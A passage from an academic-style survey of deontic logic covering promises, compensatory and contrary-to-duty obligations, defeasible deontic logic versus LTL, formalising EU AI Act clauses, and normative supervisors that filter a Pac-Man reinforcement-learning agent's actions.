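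Directed obligations can express this verdict. Kurji's logic orders worlds separately for what you owe to each person, and these orderings may conflict without making the whole system inconsistent. Verdicchio and Colombetti's definitions also allow it. Your promises to Ann and Ben are two pending commitments, and from Wednesday on it is settled that you will violate one of them, but not which. Mallya and colleagues require only that a commitment be possible to fulfil when the debtor creates it. Each of your promises meets this requirement on its own, but a single promise to be in both places would not.

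Lorini's definition works well if you make incompatible promises to Ann and Ben, but badly if you make both to Ann. With two creditors there are two violation constants, and on every history at least one of them is true for ever. With one creditor, the single constant is true for ever on every history, because you always fail to keep one promise or the other. The first half of the definition then holds for any p, so you are committed to Ann to do everything that you aren't already doing, including burning her house down. Standard deontic logic has the same kind of explosion if you delete only axiom D. Giving each commitment its own violation constant, like Mallya and colleagues' identifiers, would prevent the explosion in Lorini's definition.

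To decide where to go on Friday, you still need a judgement about what you ought to do all things considered, and axiom D is much more plausible for judgements of this kind. Loewer and Belzer capture this by distinguishing prima facie from actual obligations. Both promises create prima facie obligations, and at most one of these becomes actual. But the other can't simply disappear, because you now owe somebody a phone call and probably an apology.

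### Promises without obligations

Bergstra and Burgess go further than other writers on commitments and argue that a promise is simpler than an obligation. They define a promise as an intention, or what looks like one, that an agent has made known to at least one other agent. It has a promiser, a promisee, a body that describes what the promiser will do, and a *scope*, which is the set of agents who know about the promise. Each agent in the scope judges for itself whether the promiser has kept the promise, and raises or lowers its trust in the promiser accordingly.

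This definition is deliberately broad. Burgess developed promise theory for managing networks of computers, and the two authors want to apply it to things as well as people. The coloured bands on a resistor promise a resistance of 500 ohms, to within 5%. A router promises to accept data from certain addresses. Nobody supposes that a resistor feels obliged. They call the opposing view *obligationism*, according to which promises have a unique capacity to create obligations and the obligation captures everything there is in a promise. They have several arguments against it:

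- Some promises are about the past, such as "I promise you that I fed your cat", and nobody can have an obligation to have done something.
- Some promises are lies, and the liar has no intention of doing what he promises.
- A promise comes from one agent, who can check whether it is compatible with her other promises. Obligations come from many sources, and the person who has them may be unable to resolve the conflicts between them.
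- An obligation is a poor guide to what someone will do. A lawgiver who wants people to comply would do better to obtain their promises.

They accept that promises can create obligations, as when a witness promises to tell the truth in court, but they claim that we can explain most promises without mentioning obligations.

The first two arguments are weak. Kurji observes that Dutch has one verb, *beloven*, for promising to do something and another, *verzekeren*, for assuring someone that something is the case. The sentence about the cat is an assurance. As for lies, Kurji holds that an insincere promise is still a promise, which the liar breaks if he doesn't act. The lie is therefore a reason to think that the obligation doesn't depend on the intention. The argument about conflicts is better, but you could have checked your diary before you promised Ben your Friday evening.

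Theories on which promising *is* the making of an obligation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls normative power theories, offer a more general reply. H. L. A. Hart argued that a promise gives the promisee temporary authority over some part of the promisor's conduct. For Joseph Raz, people have the power to bind themselves because that power is valuable, since it lets them cooperate and depend on each other. David Owens's account contrasts most clearly with that of Bergstra and Burgess. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to decide whether you drive me, and I may want that right for its own sake, apart from any interest in predicting what you will do.

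On these theories, what Bergstra and Burgess call a promise is only an announcement. Announcing "I will pick you up at the airport" also makes an intention known, and people may also trust you less if you don't come. But you can drop an announced plan if you tell the other person in time, whereas after a promise you need their agreement. Promise theory can record that the promiser withdrew and that his reputation suffered, but it has no equivalent of release, because without an obligation the promisee has nothing to waive.

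Whether a record of kept and broken promises is enough depends on the application. It is enough for a router's users, who only need to know how far they can rely on the router. A buyer and a seller also need to know who owes what to whom after a late delivery, and whether one of them can release the other. Representing this requires an obligation with a debtor and a creditor.

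## Compensation, exceptions and the limits of linear temporal logic

Many contracts specify what a buyer owes if she pays late. Suppose one requires the price within seven days of the invoice or, failing that, the price plus 5% interest. A buyer who pays on the tenth day with interest has missed a deadline, but the supplier has no further claim on her, and most people would say that she has honoured the contract. By contrast, someone who breaks a promise and then apologises, as he ought to, has still broken his promise.

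Both second duties are contrary-to-duty obligations. Governatori calls duties like the buyer's *compensatory*, because fulfilling them makes the outcome legally acceptable, though worse than if there had been no violation. He also objects to the usual formula for a contrary-to-duty obligation, ¬p → O q, because its only condition is that p is false. For example, a company may have to destroy any personal data that it collected illegally. The formula "if you collected it, you ought to destroy it" would also apply to data that a court ordered the company to collect and keep. The condition of a compensatory obligation therefore has to include the violated duty as well as the fact, as in O p ∧ ¬p.

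### Chains of compensation

Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo introduced an operator for compensation, ⊗, in 2006. *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML* (2017) adopts it for a machine-readable format for legal rules. A ⊗ B means that A is obligatory and that, if someone violates A, B becomes obligatory and compensates for the violation. The operator can form chains of any length. For a supplier who charges 5% interest and then 10%, the whole arrangement is a single rule:

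invoice ⇒ pay in 7 days ⊗ pay with 5% interest ⊗ pay with 10% interest

A customer who pays within the week fulfils the first item, and the others never apply. If she misses that deadline, the second item comes into force, and if she violates that too, the third does. If she violates all three, nothing is left to compensate for the last violation, and she is in breach of contract.

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, compare this chain with three separate rules, in which each duty to pay interest applies once the previous duty has been violated. Using the chain operator instead of separate rules doesn't change a customer's duties at any stage, but it can change whether she counts as compliant overall. If she ends up paying with 10% interest, she has violated two of the separate rules and fulfilled one, so she is non-compliant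 under them. Under the chain she has complied, which Governatori and colleagues think is the correct legal view.

The order of a chain matters, and a repeated item counts only the first time. In a ⊗ b ⊗ a, the second a is redundant because it would apply only after someone has failed to do a.

Their example from real legislation is section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009, which forbids anyone without a licence to engage in credit activities and sets a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units. As a chain, this is "no credit activity ⊗ pay the penalty". The verdict seems wrong here, because few people would say that an unlicensed lender who pays the penalty has complied with the Act, even though he has settled with the state. The section also contains a criminal penalty of up to two years in prison, and describing a prison sentence as a way of complying would be stranger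 still. In a later note, Governatori acknowledges that some secondary duties have the form of compensation without legally compensating for anything, so whoever writes the chain has to decide which kind each duty is.

### Rules that give way

The lender's licence is an exception to the prohibition, and an exception isn't a violation. Defeasible deontic logic keeps the two apart. A theory in this logic has the following parts:

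- *Facts*, such as "she has a licence".
- *Strict rules*, written →, which have no exceptions and are suitable for definitions.
- *Defeasible rules*, written ⇒, whose conclusions normally follow but can give way to other rules. A subscript shows what kind of conclusion the rule yields, so order ⇒<sub>O</sub> pay means that someone who places an order normally ought to pay.
- *Defeaters*, which can block a conclusion but never establish one.
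- *Priorities* between rules. r₂ > r₁ means that r₂ wins if the two conflict.

Permissions have their own rules, marked with the subscript P. Governatori and colleagues distinguish *weak* permission, which is the absence of a contrary obligation, from *strong* permission, which requires a rule that explicitly permits the act.

A sign that permits U-turns at a traffic light shows why rules for obligations aren't enough to express strong permission. If a rule that makes U-turns obligatory is stronger than the ban on them, every driver who sees the sign has to turn round. If neither rule is stronger, they block each other, and a U-turn is permitted only in the weak sense. A defeater or a permissive rule can override the ban without obliging anyone to turn. Permissive rules also never conflict with each other, since a driver can be permitted both to turn and not to turn.

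A proof that q is obligatory requires a rule for q whose conditions hold. Every rule for the opposite of q must either have a condition that fails or be weaker than an applicable rule for q. If q comes after other items in a chain, the proof must also show that each earlier item was obligatory and was violated.

When two equally strong rules conflict, neither conclusion follows. Suppose one rule forbids vehicles from entering a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency. If neither rule has priority, an ambulance driver has no duty either to enter or to stay out. Governatori and colleagues prove that nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden, provided that the priorities aren't circular and the facts don't conflict. This gives the effect of axiom D without the explosion that conflicting obligations cause in standard deontic logic. They also show that the time needed to compute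 all the conclusions grows linearly with the size of the theory.

### A lender with and without a licence

The Australian prohibition needs two rules and a priority:

- r₁: ⇒<sub>O</sub> ¬lend ⊗ penalty
- r₂: licence ⇒<sub>P</sub> lend
- r₂ > r₁

The first rule has no conditions, so it applies to everyone by default. Suppose first that the only fact is that Ms Hill lends money.

1. There is no licence among the facts, so r₂ doesn't apply.
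2. r₁ applies, and its first item is ¬lend. The only rule for the opposite is r₂, which doesn't apply. So O ¬lend follows, and she ought not to lend.
3. She does lend, which violates O ¬lend. The second item of r₁ now comes into force.
4. No rule opposes this item. So O penalty follows, and she ought to pay the penalty.

If we add the fact that she has a licence, the result changes:

1. r₂ now applies. The opposing rule r₁ also applies, but r₂ is stronger. So P lend follows, and she may lend.
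2. O ¬lend no longer follows, because r₂ opposes it and no rule for ¬lend is stronger than r₂.
3. The second item of r₁ requires a violation of O ¬lend. There is no such obligation, so there is no violation and she owes no penalty.

Adding a fact has removed two conclusions. This can't happen in standard deontic logic or LTL, where whatever follows from some premises still follows when we add more.

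The definition treats an obligation as violated whenever its fulfilment isn't among the facts. If there are no facts about Ms Hill, ¬lend isn't among them, so the logic implies that she owes the penalty. Preventing this requires listing "she doesn't lend" as a fact. The same problem arises with the invoice rule on the third day, when the customer hasn't paid but still has four days left. Applying the chain only after the deadline avoids this, as does using a version with explicit times, such as the temporal defeasible logic for invoices and wedding cakes.

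### The Privacy Act

Permissions can also determine which prohibitions are in force. Governatori uses this to argue that LTL may be unsuitable for representing norms. His example is a fictional Privacy Act, which he modelled on Australian law. It has three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
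3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

Under the Act, medical information doesn't count as personal information. Section 2 is a compensation, since destroying the data makes up for collecting it. Governatori works out the verdict for each kind of case:

| Court order? | What the company does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| yes | anything | compliant |
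| no | collects neither kind of data | compliant |
| no | collects personal data, destroys it unread, collects no medical data | weakly compliant |
| no | collects personal data and doesn't destroy it unread | not compliant |
| no | collects medical data, whatever else it does | not compliant |

The difficult case is a company that has no court order, collects both kinds of data at once and then destroys the personal data unread. The destruction excuses the collection of personal data but doesn't mean the company was ever permitted to collect it. The condition in section 3 therefore fails, so collecting the medical data was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including corporate lawyers, law professors and high court judges, and all agreed. He doesn't claim this is a proper test, but the verdict seems clear from the text of the Act.

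To translate the Act into LTL, he writes a prohibition of p as G ¬p ("p never happens"). A permission is then the absence of such a prohibition, which is F p ("p happens sooner or later"). He also gives ⊗ a meaning on runs. A run satisfies p ⊗ q if p holds at every step, or if p fails at some step and q holds at that step or later. The Act then becomes:

| Formula | Intended meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroy) | without a court order, collecting personal data is forbidden, and destroying the data compensates for it |
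| order → F personal | with a court order, collecting personal data is permitted |
| G ¬personal → G ¬medical | if collecting personal data is forbidden, so is collecting medical data |
| F personal → F medical | if collecting personal data is permitted, so is collecting medical data |

In the run for the difficult case, there is never a court order. At step 1 the company collects personal and medical data, and at step 2 it destroys the personal data. The first formula is true because the destruction follows the collection. The second is true because there is no court order. The third is true because its condition, G ¬personal, is false. The fourth is true because the company collects both kinds of data. So the run satisfies all four formulas, although the company has broken the law.

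The formulas also reject lawful conduct. Suppose a company without a court order collects personal data, destroys it unread and collects no medical data. It is weakly compliant according to the table. But F personal is true and F medical is false, so this run violates the fourth formula. The company could satisfy the formula only by collecting medical data, which is illegal. A company with a court order that collects only personal data violates the formula too. Governatori notices that the third and fourth formulas together make F personal and F medical equivalent, but calls this harmless for his purposes. It is harmless for his paradox, but it makes the translation wrong about both of these companies.

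### A prohibition that disappears when someone breaks it

The fault is in G ¬personal. In the third formula, it is supposed to mean that collecting personal data is forbidden, but it actually means that nobody ever collects any. Once the company collects personal data, G ¬personal is false, and the ban on collecting medical data, which depends on it, lapses. In law, the first prohibition would still be in force, which is why the company needs an excuse. F personal has the corresponding defect, because under it an illegal collection counts as a permission.

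The defeasible rules don't have this problem, because they keep facts and duties separate. The Act needs four of them:

- r₁: ⇒<sub>O</sub> ¬personal ⊗ destroy
- r₂: order ⇒<sub>P</sub> personal
- r₃: ⇒<sub>O</sub> ¬medical
- r₄: P personal ⇒<sub>P</sub> medical

The priorities are r₂ > r₁ and r₄ > r₃. In the difficult case there is no court order, so r₂ doesn't apply, and O ¬personal follows from r₁. The company violates this obligation and compensates for it. But no rule yields P personal, so r₄ doesn't apply either. O ¬medical therefore follows from r₃, and the company violates it without compensation.

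Governatori attributes the paradox more broadly to how a logic defines permission. After a compensated violation, the situation is still legal in some sense. A logic that treats something as permitted whenever it is true in at least one legal situation will therefore permit the compensated violation. He thinks the paradox also arises in standard deontic logic for this reason, and conjectures that it affects every logic that defines permission this way.

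That seems right only if the acceptable worlds include those with a compensated violation. If they include only fully compliant worlds, nobody collects personal data without a court order in any of them, so collecting it isn't permitted, and neither is collecting medical data. A ranking of worlds can then place compensated violations above uncompensated ones without treating either as permitted.

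### Checking a run and deriving a duty

*Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* (2016) replies that the argument shows only that one translation fails. It was predictable that "obligatory" can't mean "always true" and "permitted" can't mean "eventually true". Instead of translating the norms one at a time, the reply uses LTL to describe which runs comply with the Act. In the notation used here, there are two kinds:

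| Runs | Formula |
|---|---|
| fully compliant | G(¬order → (¬personal ∧ ¬medical)) |
| weakly compliant | F(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroy) ∧ G(¬order → ¬medical) |

All other runs break the law. The formula G(¬order → ¬medical) means that at every step without a court order, nobody collects medical data. It is false of the bad run because the company collects medical data at step 1 without an order. The second formula also handles compensation better than Governatori's ⊗, because it requires the company to destroy data after every illegal collection. With ⊗, a company could destroy the first batch of data, then collect and keep another, and still satisfy the formula.

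Governatori had already conceded in his note that LTL could describe the right set of runs. He considers this useless because a human must first work out which norms apply and which runs violate them. If we then build the formulas from the acceptable runs, those same runs will always pass when checked against them.

The second part of this reply is weak. A lawyer can write the formulas from the text of the Act without ever having seen the system. A program can then check whether the system's behaviour satisfies them, and it may well not.

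The first part is stronger. The Act implies the rule "no medical data without a court order" without stating it. Section 3 requires a permission to collect personal data, and under section 1 only a court order provides that permission. Suppose parliament amends section 1 so that the written consent of the person concerned is also enough. In the defeasible theory, one adds the rule consent ⇒<sub>P</sub> personal and makes it stronger than r₁. The change then carries over to medical data through r₄. In LTL, someone has to find and rewrite every formula where ¬order stands for "not permitted to collect personal data", which would be difficult in an act with three hundred sections instead of three.

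LTL is well suited to checking whether a run complies with conditions that someone has already worked out. A separate task is to derive from the norms and the facts which duties are in force at a given moment. A company needs to do this before it acts, and so does an agent choosing its next step.

It is possible to do some of the second task in LTL by treating legal status as an ordinary proposition, much as Anderson did with Viol. Let *may-personal* and *may-medical* be true at the steps where the company is permitted to collect each kind of data:

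- G(may-personal ↔ order)
- G(may-medical ↔ may-personal)
- G((medical ∧ ¬may-medical) → Viol)

Collecting personal data doesn't make *may-personal* true, so on the bad run the third formula correctly yields a violation at step 1. Each formula corresponds to a part of the Act, and the amendment about consent affects only the first one. But the formulas are not defeasible. The symbol ↔ ("if and only if") in the first formula implies that a court order is the only ground for permission, so each new ground or exception requires a change to an existing formula. In defeasible logic, one can add a rule without changing the old ones.

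### Clauses from the EU's AI Act

Clauses in real legislation are often less tidy. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) examines which logical features a formal version of the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which came into force in August 2024, would need. Besides obligations, prohibitions and permissions, the law contains contrary-to-duty obligations, duties that apply only to certain agents, conditions about what someone believes, time limits, exceptions and vague terms.

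Article 16 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that the systems meet certain requirements. Under Article 20, a provider who has reason to consider that a system already on the market doesn't conform must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Lawniczak treats this as a contrary-to-duty obligation and arranges it like Chisholm's puzzle:

- The system ought to meet the requirements.
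- If it doesn't, the provider ought to take corrective action.
- If it does, the provider must not take corrective action.
- It doesn't.

The third sentence isn't in the Act, and a footnote mentions a suggestion that "need not" may be better than "must not". That reading is more plausible, since a provider is presumably free to withdraw a system that works. It also makes the example easier, because a permission not to act conflicts less directly with a duty to act than a prohibition does.

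Article 20 also differs from Chisholm's puzzle because the duty to correct depends on what the provider has reason to think, not on whether the system conforms. A provider with good but misleading evidence of a fault has to act even though nobody has violated anything. If there is a fault that nobody could have suspected, there is a violation but no duty to correct it yet. The clause also doesn't settle whether a recall compensates for the original breach, so anyone who writes "conform ⊗ correct" is making a legal judgement that isn't in the text.

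Article 23 gives importers obligations that depend on time. They must verify that a high-risk system conforms *before* they place it on the market. This is an achievement obligation with an event as its deadline. If they have sufficient reason to think it doesn't conform, they must not place it on the market *until* someone has brought it into conformity. This is a maintenance obligation.

Articles 30 and 36 involve time, a violation and a second agent. They concern *notified bodies*, organisations that assess whether AI systems conform to the Act, and the *notifying authorities* that designate them. Under Article 30, an authority may notify only bodies that have satisfied the requirements in Article 31. Under Article 36, if the authority has sufficient reason to consider that a notified body no longer meets those requirements, it must investigate without delay. If it concludes that the body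 doesn't meet them, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation.

Lawniczak points out that the duty to investigate may not be a contrary-to-duty obligation. If a body has to meet the requirements only before notification, it violates nothing if it later stops meeting them, and the authority's duty is an ordinary conditional obligation. If the body has to meet them throughout, its failure is a violation. The suitable logic therefore depends on how long the body's duty lasts. On either reading, ⊗ is the wrong operator, because the duty to investigate falls on a different agent, the authority, whose investigation doesn't make up for the body's failure.

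Lawniczak also reports first experiments with Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs. Standard deontic logic was enough for part of Article 5, which prohibits certain uses of AI. Carmo and Jones's logic of ideal and actual obligations worked for two contrary-to-duty examples. The automatic tools proved the conclusions that should follow and found counterexamples to those that shouldn't.

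Adding agents was harder. Lawniczak encoded a temporal deontic stit logic, and the tools proved most of its axioms and refuted none. But they couldn't find a model, presumably because all the logic's models are infinite, so they couldn't confirm that it is consistent. A simpler extension of Carmo and Jones's logic, with a separate obligation operator for each type of agent, handled the contrary-to-duty examples, but the tools found models with at most two possible worlds. The experiments didn't cover beliefs, exceptions or duties with time limits, so clauses like Articles 23 and 36 are left for later work.

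### Obligations as constraints on a program

Two other approaches from 2025 don't use modal logic to represent norms. In *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) use answer set programming (ASP), in which a programmer writes rules and constraints and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that satisfy them. They treat each set as a possible world. ASP has two kinds of negation. "−p" means p is definitely false, and "not p" means only that there is no proof of p.

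An obligation becomes a constraint that excludes every world without a proof of p. A constraint can only exclude worlds, so it never leads to the conclusion that people do what they ought to do. To allow for violations, Gupta and colleagues add a condition that switches the constraint off when something else establishes that p is false. Their program for Chisholm's puzzle has four lines, with the following effects:

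1. It excludes any world without a proof that Jones goes, unless he definitely doesn't go.
2. It excludes any world where he goes without a proof that he tells his neighbours.
3. It excludes any world where he doesn't go without a proof that he doesn't tell them.
4. He doesn't go.

The only remaining world is one where he neither goes nor tells them, so there is no contradiction. Treating the dog and the warning sign in the same way gives a world with both a dog and a sign. The program needs no dates, rankings or special conditional.

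But it does this by dropping an obligation as soon as someone violates it, which Gupta and colleagues consider similar to what a human would do. In the cottage example, however, the rule against dogs still applies while the dog is there. Without the fourth line, two worlds remain, one where Jones goes and tells, and one where he does neither. The program doesn't mark the second as worse. The first line excludes only worlds that leave open whether he goes, so it hardly expresses a duty to go.

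In a second version of the program, a proposition called *ignore_obligation* becomes true when Jones doesn't go. This proposition could serve as a notion of violation, although Gupta and colleagues count not needing one as an advantage over Anderson's approach.

When a permission is the condition of a rule, Gupta and colleagues translate "p is permitted" as "not −p". In the Privacy Act example, the rule "if collecting personal data is permitted, so is collecting medical data" then excludes every world where the company definitely collects no medical data, unless it definitely collects no personal data either. This is very close to Governatori's fourth formula and has the same result. The program excludes the conduct of a company that illegally collects personal data, destroys it and collects no medical data.

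As with LTL, the problem is in the translation, not in ASP itself. Gupta and colleagues cite 2024 work by Governatori that implements defeasible deontic logic in ASP, using a program that interprets the rules instead of turning each norm directly into a constraint.

### Norms as default rules

*A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) starts from default logic, in which a rule has a condition, a conclusion and a list of statements that must not be provably false. One of its examples is the rule that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, the small leather boxes used in Jewish prayer, unless it is night. The exception is part of the rule, whereas in defeasible deontic logic it would typically be a separate rule with a higher priority.

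Each line of a proof in their system carries two sets of formulas, one for what must follow from the assumptions and one for what must not. This makes it possible to check each step for exceptions without examining the rest of the theory. They prove that the system derives exactly the conclusions it should.

Each line also has a label showing whether it is about facts, obligations or permissions. Piazza and Sabatini compare a formula to a playing card, which can have different functions in different games. The labels would prevent the mistake in the LTL version of the Privacy Act, because the conclusion that a company has collected personal data is about facts and can't serve as a premise where a rule requires a permission.

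Default rules can conflict, and there may then be several maximal consistent sets of conclusions. Piazza and Sabatini accept an obligation if it belongs to at least one of these sets, which logicians call *credulous* reasoning. In their defeasible deontic logic, Governatori and colleagues instead take a *sceptical* approach and accept neither side of an unresolved conflict.

If neither of the incompatible promises to Ann and Ben has priority, the credulous approach gives one set of conclusions in which you ought to help Ann and another in which you ought to help Ben. On the sceptical approach, you have no duty to help either. Piazza and Sabatini argue that scepticism rules out obligations too early, and this seems right here, because staying at home would wrong both friends. But an agent that has to act still needs a priority between the promises, or some way of choosing which one to break.

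## Normative supervisors that filter a learning agent's actions

Because a reward doesn't show whether an action is forbidden or only unprofitable, an agent that learned its behaviour from rewards may have no norms. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) proposed adding norms after training. The supervisor is a separate module that uses defeasible deontic logic to remove forbidden actions from the agent's options before it chooses one. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) described the module in more detail and reported longer tests. Governatori co-wrote both papers.

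### From a game position to a list of moves

The test case is the arcade game Pac-Man. The agent moves through a maze, collecting food pellets and avoiding two ghosts that can kill it. If it eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and it can eat them for 200 points each. In the "vegan" version of the game, the agent ought not to eat ghosts.

The agent learned to play through Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. These estimates are called Q-values, and the trained agent takes the action with the highest one. The supervisor changes only the list of actions the agent chooses from, not the Q-values.

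"Eat" isn't on that list, which contains only North, South, East, West and Stop. So besides obligations and prohibitions, the supervisor needs *constitutive* norms, which specify what counts as what. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is close enough to end up in the same cell.

Suppose Pac-Man is in row 3, a scared ghost is directly north of it in row 5, and there are walls to the east and west. The supervisor then works as follows:

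1. It receives the positions, the ghost's condition and the possible actions (North, South and Stop), and translates them into facts.
2. It adds the norm ⇒<sub>O</sub> ¬eat and the constitutive norms that matter in this position. The ghost could move to row 4, so a move north could end in eating it. A further rule yields O ¬north from this fact and O ¬eat.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives the conclusions, including O ¬eat and O ¬north.
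4. The supervisor removes North from the list.
5. The agent takes South or Stop, whichever has the higher Q-value, even if North had the highest of all.

This is deliberately cautious, since the ghost might have moved away. The supervisor repeats the whole procedure at every step, so its users can change the norms without retraining the agent. SPINdle took an average of 1.1 milliseconds to derive the conclusions on a laptop.

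### When no action complies

If Pac-Man is in a corridor with a scared ghost on each side, every action may count as eating a ghost, and step 4 leaves an empty list. The supervisor then looks for the least bad action. For each action, it assumes that the action is obligatory and runs the prover again. It scores the action by counting the rules that apply and subtracting those that the assumption defeats. The agent chooses by Q-value among the actions with the highest score. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who held that, when norms conflict, one should prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

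Counting rules treats every norm as equally important. An agent that has to break either one serious rule or two trivial ones will break the serious one. The count also depends on how the norms are written, because splitting a prohibition into two rules doubles its weight. In *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a dissertation on the supervisor, Neufeld (2023) uses this by adding a second rule against eating the blue ghost. The new rule forbids nothing new, but it makes eating the blue ghost count as two violations. In 1,000 games Pac-Man then ate 2 blue ghosts and 34 orange ones, compared with 23 and 20 without the extra rule.

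The original supervisor also has trouble with duties that more than one action could fulfil. It removes an action only if the prover derives a prohibition of that action. Suppose Pac-Man ought to leave its cell, and both North and South count as leaving. Rules that make North and South obligatory would exclude Stop, but Pac-Man can perform only one action at a time, so each duty would also forbid the other action.

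The dissertation solves this with a second version of the reasoning procedure, which assumes that the agent performs an action, rather than that the action is obligatory, and counts the obligations that remain unfulfilled. North and South then both comply, and Stop doesn't. This version runs the prover once for every available action, while the first version usually runs it once per step.

The second version also handles the incompatible promises to Ann and Ben sensibly. Helping Ann or looking after Ben's children leaves one obligation unfulfilled, while staying at home leaves two. The supervisor would therefore exclude staying at home and let the agent choose between the other two according to its own preferences.

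### A secondary duty, before and after the violation

Neufeld and colleagues tested a contrary-to-duty norm modelled on the gentle murder example. The norm, written eat ⇒<sub>O</sub> stop, requires Pac-Man to stand still if it does eat a ghost. They applied it to a position from an earlier game, in which one scared ghost is immediately to the east and another is round a corner to the north-west. Pac-Man can go east, go west or stop, and all three actions count as eating a ghost.

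1. In the first run, the prover derives O ¬eat, and from it a prohibition of each of the three actions. It doesn't derive O stop, because "eat" isn't among the facts.
2. No action is left, so the supervisor considers each action separately. If it supposes that Pac-Man ought to go east, "eat" follows, because going east counts as eating a ghost. The secondary rule now applies and requires Pac-Man to stop. Going east therefore conflicts with both norms, and so does going west.
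3. Stopping conflicts only with the ban on eating ghosts, so it has the best score.

Without the secondary rule, all three actions would have the same score, but the rule makes the supervisor allow only Stop. The duty to stop arises only if a violation is assumed, so it never interferes with the primary duty while Pac-Man can still comply.

In another of the dissertation's games, the secondary duty comes after the violation. A merchant has to cross a forest to reach a market. It ought to stay out of dangerous areas, but if bandits attack it in one, it ought to negotiate, which it does by handing over its goods. The prover derives the duty to negotiate only once the merchant is inside such an area and under attack. The primary obligation remains in force, unlike in Gupta and colleagues' program, which drops an obligation as soon as someone violates it. Every action leaves the primary obligation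 unfulfilled at that moment, but handing over the goods fulfils the secondary one, so the supervisor selects it.

The merchant has to cross one dangerous area and can then choose between a second one and a safe path. With the supervisor, it crossed the first area, gave up its goods and then took the safe path. Neufeld also worked out by hand the effect of constraining the merchant with LTL formulas instead. A formula for full compliance would keep it near its home forever, because it couldn't go further without crossing the first area. A formula for weak compliance would let it go through both areas as long as it negotiated each time. An LTL formula only separates acceptable runs from unacceptable ones, so neither formula expresses that the merchant should enter danger only when it has to.

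### Results in Pac-Man

The main experiments used a maze of 20 by 11 cells with 97 food pellets. The agent gains 10 points for each pellet and 500 for a win, and loses 1 point per step. The highest possible score is 2,170, or 1,370 without eating ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues trained two policies for 250 games each. The "safe" policy learned to avoid all ghosts because its training didn't distinguish scared ghosts from others, while the "hungry" policy learned to eat the scared ones. They then tested each combination of policy and norms in 1,000 games.

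| Policy | Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | none | 90.5% | 1,208 | 67 |
| safe | eat no ghosts | 91.4% | 1,217 | 20 |
| hungry | none | 90.9% | 1,608 | about 1,740 |
| hungry | eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 43 |
| hungry | eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | no blue, about 790 orange |

The supervisor prevented nearly all of the hungry policy's violations without making it lose more often. The average score fell by about 400 points, mostly because Pac-Man no longer earned points for eating ghosts. In the first tests, in 2021, the hungry policy ate no ghosts under the vegan norm, but those tests covered only 100 games per condition.

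The dissertation's results for a much smaller maze are less favourable. The supervisor prevented every violation, but the share of games won fell from 68.5% to 46.6%, and the average score from 442 to 25. Neufeld thinks this is because the small maze has few safe places, so removing a move more often leaves Pac-Man with a losing one. How much the filter lowers performance therefore depends on how many good alternatives the environment offers.

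Whenever no action complies, the supervisor saves a timestamped report with the positions and the possible actions. Someone can later feed the same position back into the supervisor to see which rules applied. Neufeld and colleagues used the reports to confirm that Pac-Man ate ghosts only when it had no alternative. They also proved that it can lack an alternative only when it is between two scared ghosts or in a dead end with one.

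But the reports include only violations that the supervisor can predict. In an early test of the "vegetarian" norm, which forbids eating blue ghosts but not other ghosts, Pac-Man ate one blue ghost in 100 games, and the supervisor did not report it. Pac-Man and the ghost had entered a power pellet's cell at the same time. The ghost became scared only at that moment, so no rule had forbidden the move. A complete record would also require checking what happened after each move against the norms.

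The supervisor can store facts from earlier in a game, so a norm can depend on the past. Under one such norm, Pac-Man may eat any ghost once it has eaten one illegally. This led to 55 violations and 97 eaten ghosts in 1,000 games. Under another, it may then eat only a second ghost of the same colour, which led to 57 violations and 68 eaten ghosts. The plain vegan norm led to 43 violations. Neufeld and colleagues think the other two led to more because the agent went on learning and got more reward from eating ghosts, but the difference is small enough to be chance. They suggest that an agent shouldn't collect rewards for violations, which is sensible either way and raises the question of how to use norms during training.

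### A deadline that the filter can't protect

The supervisor, in Neufeld's words, "can only prevent actions that are immediately problematic". Pac-Man can walk into a corridor where two ghosts will trap it, because no norm forbids any step until it is too late. Neufeld and colleagues tried to prevent such situations by adding a norm against entering the cells with power pellets, since ghosts that never become scared can't be eaten. Pac-Man then ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games. The ban created more places where ghosts could trap it. The policy also did not account for the ban, so it sometimes kept ranking a forbidden move first and Stop second, which left Pac-Man standing still until a ghost killed it.

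The limit is clearer with deadlines. Suppose a robot must deliver a parcel to an office by step 3. It moves along a corridor of numbered cells, at most one cell per step. The robot starts in cell 2, the office is in cell 0, and the robot has been trained to prefer a charger in cell 3. If it goes to the charger first, it will be in cell 3 at step 1 and can get no closer to the office than cell 1 by step 3.

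A supervisor with the norm "there is a violation if step 3 arrives without a delivery" would allow the move to the charger, because that move doesn't itself cause a violation. It would detect a problem only at step 2, when no available action delivers the parcel in time. It would therefore report the last move instead of the first, which was the mistake. By Verdicchio and Colombetti's definition, the robot has been in breach since step 1, when it became settled that the parcel would be late.

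Writing the norm as a duty to deliver at every step until the deadline doesn't help. No single move can deliver the parcel at step 0, so every action would violate the norm equally. The supervisor would report a violation immediately and still let the robot go to the charger.

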